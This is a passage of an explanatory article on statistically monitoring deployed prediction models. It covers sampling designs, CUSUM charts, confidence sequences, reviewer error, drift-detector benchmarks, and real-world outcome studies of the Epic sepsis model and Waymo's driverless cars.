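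The best split, known as Neyman allocation, makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its errors. This gives roughly 213, 111 and 76 claims, close to the split in the table. But an operator needs to know the error rates to calculate it. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring. They sample each group in proportion to its size and, within each group, are more likely to select cases that look doubtful from the model's scores.

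Their largest test used a private dataset of 342,035 cases with an error rate of 0.44%. With 500 checks, the combined method had a mean squared error about six times lower than simple random sampling, which would have needed around 3,000 checks to do as well. Grouping alone reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 2.6, and giving doubtful cases a higher chance of selection alone reduced it by a factor of 4.2. Across datasets, the combined method's gain ranged from a factor of about 9 on one set of handwritten digits to 1.4 on credit defaults. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring doubtful cases without grouping did slightly worse than simple random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* does not use unequal selection chances within groups, on the ground that they add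 little once there are many groups with Neyman allocation.

The same weighting works when some errors cost more than others. The insurer could check every claim above £100,000 and 1% of the rest, then give the large claims a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 100. But every case must have some chance of being selected. If the insurer stopped checking its most confident decisions to save money, no weighting could account for the errors among them. With the split in the table, the ruling's 400 new errors would raise the expected number found in that group from 1 to 6 and the estimate to 800.

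### A failing subgroup behind a good average

Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's monthly claims come with documents in a foreign language, and the model gets 12% of those claims wrong, or 120 errors. The other 19,000 claims contain 280 errors, a rate of about 1.5%, and the overall rate is still 2%.

A random sample of 400 would include about 20 of the foreign-language claims. There is an 8% chance that none of those 20 would contain an error. If the expert found two errors, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. The insurer would learn almost nothing about the error rate for these customers, even though the same sample gave a reasonably precise estimate for the whole business. To do better, it has to sample these claims as a separate stratum. Checking 100 of them would give their error rate to within about 6 points, and the weights would keep the overall estimate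 correct.

This works for groups that somebody thought of in advance. Dolin and colleagues also describe, as an open problem, searching the data for the subgroup above some minimum size where performance has fallen most. A search through many groups can find a bad one by chance. If an operator tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

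### Why weekly checks inflate false alarms

Testing one group repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the insurer checks about 92 claims a week and, every Monday, tests whether the error rate so far is above 2%. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the insurer runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. Each extra Monday test increases the overall chance, and an alarm counts even if the next week's figures look normal.

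*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the false-alarm rates for tests at equal intervals on accumulating data.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. An insurer that tested each week's claims separately would do worse, with a 93% chance of a false alarm within a year, because the results would be independent. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, Heinrichs (2023) simulated a model whose accuracy stayed at 90% and repeatedly tested a moving window of results. Without a correction, the tests raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs.

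The insurer could divide the 5% among its 52 tests and require a p-value below about 0.1% each week. This controls false alarms but uses the data inefficiently, because it ignores how much the tests overlap when each one includes the data from earlier weeks. CUSUM charts and confidence sequences use the data more efficiently.

### The cumulative sum chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that rises with each error and falls with each correct decision. Factories and hospitals used it long before anyone monitored AI. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, set out a version for outcomes that are either right or wrong:

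1. Choose an acceptable error rate, c₀, and the smallest unacceptable one, c₁. The insurer might choose 2% and 4%.
2. Start the score at zero.
3. After each wrong decision, add ln(c₁/c₀), which is 0.693. After each correct one, add ln((1 − c₁)/(1 − c₀)), which is −0.0206.
4. If the score falls below zero, set it back to zero.
5. Raise an alarm when the score passes a limit, h. Investigate, then restart from zero.

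In symbols, the score is Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), where Wₜ is the amount from step 3. About 34 correct decisions cancel one error, so the score keeps falling back to zero if one decision in 50 is wrong but rises if one in 25 is wrong.

There is no simple formula for the limit, so Hubig and colleagues find it by simulation. They generate many sequences of outcomes at the acceptable error rate, record the highest score in each, and set the limit so that only 5% of the sequences exceed it. For an insurer that checks 4,800 claims a year, the limit is about 6. If the error rate doubles, the score reaches the limit after just under 700 checked claims on average, or seven to eight weeks.

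Designers can instead set the limit by average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* explains that this average should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Hubig and colleagues prefer to use a false-alarm probability because run lengths vary so widely that a hospital can't learn much from the average about its chance of an early false alarm. They also describe a risk-adjusted chart, in which a bad outcome adds less to the total for a high-risk patient than for a low-risk one. The insurer could adjust for the complexity of claims in the same way, so that a month of unusually complex claims doesn't set off the alarm.

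The chart can't make up for a shortage of cases. In simulations, small hospitals had 7 relevant patients a year, medium ones 42 and large ones 105. The chart raised no alarm within the year for most of the small hospitals whose performance had worsened. For a complication with a rate of 1.25%, a single occurrence triggered the alarm at a small hospital, which raised the false-alarm rate to about 15%, compared with a target of 5%.

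### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate at one sample size, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each case checked, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An operator can therefore look at the interval after every case and stop sampling at any point, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains.

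One way to build such a sequence is through an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the insurer's error rate is 2%. After each wrong decision the gambler's money doubles (0.04/0.02). After each correct one it shrinks by a factor of 0.9796 (0.96/0.98). If the rate really is 2%, the average factor is:

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 = 1

The game is then fair, and in a fair game that starts at £1 and allows no debt, the chance of ever holding £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The insurer can therefore reject the 2% figure as soon as the gambler has £20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting it if it is true. To get an interval, the insurer runs the same kind of bet against every possible error rate, spreading the money over many alternatives, and keeps the rates against which the gambler has less than £20.

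Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, turn confidence sequences into an alarm:

1. Before release, use labelled cases to calculate an upper limit, U, on the model's error rate. An ordinary interval will do, because the operator uses it only once.
2. Choose a tolerated increase, ε.
3. After each new label or batch of labels, use a confidence sequence to calculate a lower limit, L, on the current error rate.
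4. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it distorted images, tolerating an increase of 10 percentage points in its error rate. They tried several distortions, including blurring and scribbled zigzags, but only shifting the digits to one side consistently set off the alarm. That shift reduced the network's accuracy the most, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A test for changed inputs could have raised an alarm for any of the distortions.

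This protection makes late changes slow to detect. The logarithm of the gambler's money moves by the same steps as the CUSUM score, except that it can fall below zero. After a year at a 2% error rate, the gambler has almost nothing left. If the error rate then doubled, the gambler would need around 4,200 more checked claims on average to reach £20, compared with under 700 for the CUSUM to raise an alarm. Operators can avoid this problem by starting a new test at every step, but they then lose the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen. At the 5% level, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead guarantee an average of at least 20 steps before a false alarm.

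Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, applied both kinds of test to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using a sample of 20,000 loans each month. Xu first simulated what would happen if the relation between the models' scores and early repayment never changed. For a model retrained every January, the simulation reproduced 78% of the monthly variance in ranking accuracy between 2004 and 2015, and 70% between 2016 and August 2025. These estimates have wide margins of error, but a manager who reacted to every dip would probably have spent much of the time responding to noise and changes in the mix of loans.

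From 2016 onwards, the test with a lasting 5% guarantee found no unacceptable weakening of that relation. A test that restarted every month signalled a weakening in April 2018, for a model not retrained since 2015. When Xu simulated the same months with no change, the restarting test raised an alarm in fewer than 2% of runs. The two results are compatible because the restarting test checks for any change, while the other checks for a fall below a set boundary.

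Confidence sequences are already in commercial use. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built them into its service for comparing versions of a website, because the service's customers want to look at results before an experiment ends.

### The quality of the check

All of these calculations assume that the person checking gets the right answer, but people often disagree about what the right answer is. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

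One way to measure reviewers' mistakes is to give them cases with known answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, did this for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of software projects judged 296 code changes written by AI, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers did not know which were which, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR compares each model's acceptance rate with 68% instead of 100%.

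Reviewers' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose the insurer's experts miss 10% of wrong decisions and also mark 2% of correct decisions as wrong, which sounds careful. They will report an error rate of 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 3.8%, nearly twice the true figure. Checking more claims makes this wrong answer more precise. If the insurer knows the experts' rate of false accusations, f, and of missed errors, m, it can correct the result:

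true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

To estimate f and m, it can slip in old claims that a court or a senior panel has already settled. It would need a lot of them, because even with 400 correctly decided claims, the margin on f would be about 1.4 points.

Reviewers also make different judgments if they see the model's answer first. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and moved their answers towards the model's. Grading the model against these answers raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some labels, because the model's suggestions had influenced the answers. The effect may be smaller where there is a clear right answer, but an expert who has just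 read "refuse, the policy lapsed on 3 March" is less likely to look for a renewal letter.

Blind double review addresses both problems. Two experts each decide the claim from the original file, without seeing the model's decision, its explanation or the other expert's decision. A third, more senior person settles any disagreement. Nobody compares the result with the model's decision until then. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelling texts similarly made their own judgments before they saw the model's, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. Seeing the model's answer afterwards was useful, because in several cases the model was right about something the annotators had overlooked.

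If two experts each independently missed 10% of wrong decisions, both would miss only 1%. The real gain from a second expert is smaller, because experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, and two people who follow the same outdated manual will give the same wrong answer. Reviewers can also have a high rate of agreement by chance. Two reviewers who each picked 2% of decisions at random and called them wrong would agree on 96% of all cases. A more informative measure is how often the second reviewer also objects when the first one does.

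Having two people review every case halves the number of cases an operator can check on a given budget, so the insurer might do this for only 100 of its 400 claims and use those to estimate how often its reviewers make mistakes. It could also have a second AI model do much of the reading and use human reviewers to correct for that model's errors.

### What a sample cannot catch

Suppose one of the insurer's 20,000 monthly decisions is disastrously wrong, such as a refusal to pay for an urgent operation. A random sample of 400 decisions has a 2% chance of including it. If one such error occurs every month for a year, the chance that the monthly samples include at least one of them is about 22%.

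Chatbots with many users have this problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that about 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and notes that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. At that rate, an operator would have to read 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 4 million to collect 400. Oversampling likely cases helps only if a filter can identify them, and the operator still has to sample the messages the filter didn't flag, because even if only a small share of those are real cases, they can outnumber the cases the filter caught.

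Sampling also fails when nobody can establish the correct answer. If the expert can't resolve 40 of the insurer's 400 claims because documents are missing, and finds 8 errors in the other 360, the error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Leaving out the 40 would understate the error rate if they are more likely to be wrong than the rest, as claims with missing documents probably are. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range, because about the same proportion of claims would be unresolved. If a lender sampled the applicants it had refused, every case would be unresolved.

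## Controlled tests of drift alarms

A lender can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can still run drift alarms on their applications. Measuring how often such an alarm is right requires knowing when the data really changed, which nobody knows in a live system. Researchers therefore take recorded data, alter it from a chosen point onwards, and count the alarms before and after that point.

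### An experiment on card fraud

Solozobov ran such an experiment on the IEEE-CIS Fraud Detection dataset, a public collection of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, over 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and monitored it over five further 30-day windows.

The monitoring used three kinds of proxy: the distribution of the model's scores, the distributions of 52 inputs, and the model's uncertainty. Solozobov combined these with information about labels into a score from 0 to 1 for how well the available evidence supports decisions about the model. Half of the weight goes to how many recent cases have labels and how old those labels are, which an operator knows without proxies. The other half goes to the proxies' estimates of how reliable the model is and how closely current data resemble older data.

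Each window came in four versions, one of which had no added drift. For covariate shift, Solozobov added random noise to three inputs, increasing it from 0.3 to 2 standard deviations. For mixed drift, Solozobov added slightly less noise and also flipped transaction labels, increasing the share flipped from 3% to 30%. For concept drift, Solozobov left the inputs unchanged but relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, until the fraud rate dropped to 0.2%.

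| Combined score in each window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added drift | 0.751 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.456 | 0.294 |
| Covariate shift | 0.653 | 0.497 | 0.439 | 0.306 | 0.105 |
| Mixed drift | 0.655 | 0.509 | 0.460 | 0.336 | 0.159 |
| Concept drift, same inputs | 0.751 | 0.607 | 0.573 | 0.456 | 0.294 |

Solozobov counted drift as detected if the score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same window without drift. By that rule, the proxies detected covariate shift and mixed drift in all five windows and concept drift in none. When Solozobov calculated the score for the last window from the true labels instead, it fell to 0.008 under concept drift. The proxies could not detect this drop because every input was the same as before.

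The perfect results for the other two kinds of drift would be hard to match in live operation, because an operator has no drift-free copy of each month to compare scores with. It would need a fixed alarm level instead. At 0.5, the score at which Solozobov calls the evidence insufficient, the alarm would go off in four of the five windows with covariate shift, three of the five with mixed drift and two of the five with no added drift. Solozobov reasonably treats the two alarms without added drift as correct warnings, because labels became scarcer and older as the experiment went on. But the operator would still not know whether anything had drifted.

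The added noise was also unusually easy to detect. The population stability index for the inputs was between 12.9 and 15.1, compared with an alarm level of 0.25. For a variable with a bell-shaped distribution, noise of 0.3 standard deviations would give an index below 0.004. Some of the three inputs probably take only a few distinct values, so even slight noise moves cases into bands that were almost empty and greatly raises the index. Real changes in customers' behaviour would rarely have this effect.

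Solozobov also simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. Without drift, the score fell to 0.42 by day 60 and 0.04 by day 180. With concept drift, it fell to 0.24 and 0.01 by the same days. These figures follow from formulas Solozobov chose, such as one in which the value of old labels decays as e^(−0.02t), where t is their age in days. From the simulation, Solozobov tentatively suggested that operators check some cases against ground truth at least every 30 days. Slower decay would have given a longer interval.

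This single-author study used one dataset, artificial drift and a deliberately simple model. It tested only three of the seven kinds of proxy that Solozobov proposes. The other four are disagreement between models, operational signals such as complaints and overrides, outcomes that arrive early, and substitute labels from other sources. Solozobov rates all four as moderately able to detect concept drift, based on judgement rather than measurement. Some of them carry information about outcomes, so a system that included them might have done better than zero out of five.

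### Benchmarks of many detectors

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of change. An alarm counted as correct only if it came within a set number of cases after the change. They ranked the detectors by an F1 score that penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

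The table gives the average ranks of five detectors for sudden changes, where 1 is the best possible rank.

| Detector | What it monitors | Input columns reordered | High values of one input removed | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| STUDD | How well a second model imitates the first | 6.8 | 6.4 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
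| CUSUM | Errors | 11.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

ABCD(X) was the best detector on every dataset when the researchers reordered the input columns, as a broken data feed might. It came near the bottom when they relabelled a class, as theory predicts for a detector that monitors only the inputs. More surprisingly, it also did badly when they removed every case in which one input was above its median, although this changes the inputs a lot. So a detector may miss a change even when the change is detectable in principle.

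SEED and STEPD did well on all four changes because they track the model's errors. But the experiment supplied each label immediately after the decision. If the insurer's labels took six months to arrive, these detectors would raise the same alarms six months late.

Operators who don't get labels promptly have fewer methods to choose from. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) reviewed 61 publications on detection without labels in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. Only 10 met their criteria, which included needing no labels at any stage and giving enough detail for others to rebuild the method. They tested seven of these on 11 real data streams, in about 2,700 combinations of settings and streams, and no detector was consistently the best.

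In only one stream did the researchers know exactly when each drift happened and have stable periods in between. It came from a trap with a sensor that records insects' wingbeats, which change with temperature. Whoever controlled the temperature could therefore create drift, and this stream contained five sudden changes. Lukats and colleagues scored each detector as follows:

score = (average time between false alarms / average time to detection) × share of drifts detected

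D3 scored highest, at about 105. It trains a classifier to tell recent cases from older ones and raises an alarm if the classifier succeeds. D3 raised a false alarm about every 20,700 cases but missed three of the five drifts. Another detector, BNDM, found all five but raised a false alarm about every 4,900 cases and scored 34. An insurer that cared most about catching every failure would probably still choose BNDM.

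These results are for each detector's best settings, which the researchers could identify only because they knew when the drifts had happened. Other settings often failed completely. The researchers discarded about half of the runs of one detector, UDetect, and more than a third of those of another, OCDD, because the detector either never raised an alarm or raised one at regular intervals regardless of the data. An operator choosing settings for a new system might not notice, since a detector that can't raise an alarm looks the same as a working detector on a stable system.

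For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to use indirect measures, such as the accuracy of a classifier that started afresh after each alarm. This measure favours detectors that raise many alarms, and earlier work had found that retraining at fixed intervals could beat sophisticated detectors. The detector IBDD had the best or joint-best accuracy on five of the 11 streams, but on the insect stream with known drifts it missed 40% of them and scored only 7. No detector was best overall, partly because there was no good way to measure their performance.

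### Trying to flag only harmful shifts

Most of these detectors raise an alarm whether or not the change makes the model worse. Some newer methods try to ignore harmless changes.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm, which compares a lower limit on the current error rate with an upper limit on the old one. Their version replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts where the first is likely to be wrong:

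1. Train the second model on old labelled cases to predict the size of the first model's error.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a threshold so that most cases above it really do have large errors.
3. After release, track the share of cases above the threshold with a confidence sequence.
4. Raise an alarm when that share is clearly higher than the old rate of large errors, after allowing for false flags and a tolerated increase.

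For example, the insurer's second model might flag 300 claims in a normal month. Of these, 240 are among the month's 400 wrong decisions and 60 are correct decisions flagged by mistake. If a wet winter raises the number of flags to 700 and still no more than 60 are false, at least 640 decisions must be wrong. That is well above the usual 400, so the insurer can raise an alarm without any new labels.

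The guarantee against false alarms depends on false flags becoming no more common after release. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that this always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic settings. The assumption does not prevent missed failures. If errors rose to 600 and the second model still flagged 60% of them, the insurer would have 420 flags, including 60 false ones. Subtracting those would leave 360, fewer than the 400 errors of a normal month, so the insurer would get no alarm. The court ruling that doubled the insurer's errors would not change the number of flags, because the claims stayed the same.

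To test whether a second model could find large errors, the researchers used data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They removed most of one group from the training data, such as 80% of the cases with above-median values of some input, and then gradually brought that group back after release. The second models predicted the size of errors poorly, explaining less than 30% of the variation. They still flagged between 40% and 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of their flags were false, although in some tests this reached 40%. These figures are for individual cases. For the complete method, which raises the alarms, the researchers report a high detection rate and controlled false alarms under covariate shift, label shift, and natural changes over time and between places. The test on individual cases favours the method, because the first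 model fails on a recognisable group that the second can learn to spot.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that measures disagreement among models that all fit the training data reasonably well. If these models disagree more about new cases than about familiar ones, the training data no longer determine the answer, and the deployed model's predictions may be unreliable. A harmless change, such as more customers of a familiar type, should cause little extra disagreement. D3M does not need the training data after the model is released, which helps hospitals that can't keep patient records with the model.

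Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, D3M rarely raises an alarm for harmless shifts and reliably detects harmful ones. They tested it on artificial data, real images and healthcare records. They acknowledge that its detection rate varied more between repeated runs, so it needs stricter settings and a larger initial search to find them. Like the second model in Amoukou and colleagues' method, D3M cannot detect a change that leaves the inputs the same.

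Weighted conformal martingales, which Prinster and colleagues proposed in 2025, build on the monitors that score how unusual each case is. The martingale is the monitor's running total of evidence, like the gambler's money. An ordinary martingale would grow after any noticeable change in the mix of cases. The weighted version counts old cases more heavily if they resemble the new ones, so it can adapt to a mild covariate shift without raising an alarm. According to Solozobov, it still raises an alarm for an extreme covariate shift, or for concept drift that leaves some trace in the data the monitor receives. If the inputs have not changed, that trace has to come from labels. The method could therefore help an insurer interpret its sampled checks, but not replace them.

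No common test has compared these three methods. The 2026 benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues includes none of them, and each method's developers chose their own data and shifts, so their results do not show which method would work best for a given operator.

### From injected drift to a live system

Tests with injected drift are good at exposing a detector's blind spots. If a detector misses a large, deliberate change, an operator has little reason to trust it to catch a similar one in use. Detection rates from these tests are harder to apply to real use because they depend on which changes the researchers chose. Solozobov's detection rate across all 15 windows with added drift was 67% because two of the three scenarios altered the inputs, and it would have been zero with only the concept-drift scenario.

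Real drift is also less orderly than the drift in these tests. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled their data, which removes the effects of seasons and holidays, a common source of alarms about harmless changes. Their detectors also mostly did worse when a change was gradual. Methods that rely on inputs assume that P(Y|X) stays the same, and Dolin and colleagues point out that an operator usually can't verify this without testing it explicitly.

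The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often harmful drift occurs. Every stream in Cerqueira and colleagues' benchmark contained a drift, but an insurer might have one harmful drift in 24 months. Suppose its alarm detects 90% of harmful drifts and goes off in 10% of the other months. Over 240 months, it would raise 9 correct alarms and 23 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Leest and colleagues cite other researchers' interviews and case studies, in which practitioners called this alert fatigue a critical problem in monitoring.

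An operator can get more relevant figures by testing an alarm on its own past data. The insurer could run the alarm on past months, in their original order, for which it already has appeal results, and count how often the alarm goes off when the error rate was stable. It could then alter copies of those months, for instance by gradually raising the share of complex claims, and check whether the alarm goes off by the time the error rate passes the tolerated level.

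## Studies that followed deployed systems to their real outcomes

Once an operator has outcomes for past decisions, it can use them to test alarms and also to measure how well the live system did, by linking each output to what happened afterwards. Few operators seem to plan for this. In medicine, only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review that Dolin and colleagues cite.

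### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

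They measured the model by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so MedCity News (2021) was wrong to interpret the result as meaning that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

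The score at which a hospital sets the alert also affects what doctors and nurses experience. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) cites figures in which the model, at standard settings, detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 100 typical stays, about 7 patients had sepsis. The model raised alerts for about 19 patients, of whom only 2 had sepsis.

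Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it reduces false alarms. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it also misses more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The two sides also tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that validations at various hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

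Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to it. The first version kept scoring the same patients in the background, so differences between patients cannot explain a difference between the versions. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the second version did better at all four.

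The table shows the second version's results with each health system's alert threshold set to detect 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
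| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy these settings from another. Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold. The last column shows patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores for such patients, so the researchers left them out. The model detected only about 42% of Michigan's cases if these patients count as missed.

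The alerts also look less useful when counted individually, because staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The study did not measure whether the model reduced deaths. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

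A model with a good AUC can still produce alerts that are nearly useless. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will return to hospital. Its AUC was above the usual standard, but most of the patients it flagged as high-risk did not return. The oversight committee discovered this by asking how often a flag was correct. IHI recommends that hospitals also measure whether patients benefit and whether clinicians use the tool, but acknowledges that most lack the staff and money to do so thoroughly.

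### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good case for outcome monitoring because an injury crash is easier to recognise than the onset of sepsis. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, publishes an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected with human drivers. For crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, the figures are about 3 and 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven enough miles for a reliable comparison.

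The human rate comes from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. It then raises the human rate because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This last adjustment makes the reduction larger, but without it the human rate would still be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%.

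Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because it has no data on human mileage by time of day. Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the human drivers also include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. They are therefore the right comparison group for estimating the effect of replacing average driving with Waymo, but not for judging whether its cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

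Waymo has a stake in the result, though it publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower for all such crashes and 81% lower for injury crashes, the latter close to the company's own figure. Waymo would have needed about 203 of these crashes to match human drivers, so the researchers would have had to misjudge many reports to reverse the result.

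Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower streets probably explain part of the difference in injuries.

The IIHS study is only partly independent, because the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

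A record built up over years may also describe software that no longer runs. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises this concern in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo acknowledges that it pools many software releases, since splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. A release that doubled the injury-crash rate would have about 13 such crashes in its first 10 million miles instead of 7, and a test at the 5% significance level would miss the change about 31% of the time.

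Recalls can reveal problems that the crash rate cannot. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then filed two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. The first followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes in October and November. The second followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but moved off again when passing traffic blocked its view of the officer.

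The closed-lane incidents are consistent with the 82% figure because they happened after June, caused no injuries and took place on freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. They show that a car with a low average crash rate can still fail repeatedly in a particular situation. Waymo has acted on this kind of evidence without a statistically significant number of injuries. In April 2026, after one empty car failed to stop for a flooded road, the company restricted its fleet the same day and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports.

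Incident records can also show whether a repair worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations and counted at least five after the company said it had fixed the problem, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. A year later federal regulators opened an inquiry into the repair. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the known violations came after Waymo announced the repair. The count shows that the problem continued, but it doesn't prove that the update had no effect, because Waymo's mileage was also growing.

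### Activity is not an outcome

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, but people wouldn't judge its safety by that number. In office work, people can more easily mistake a lot of activity for good results.

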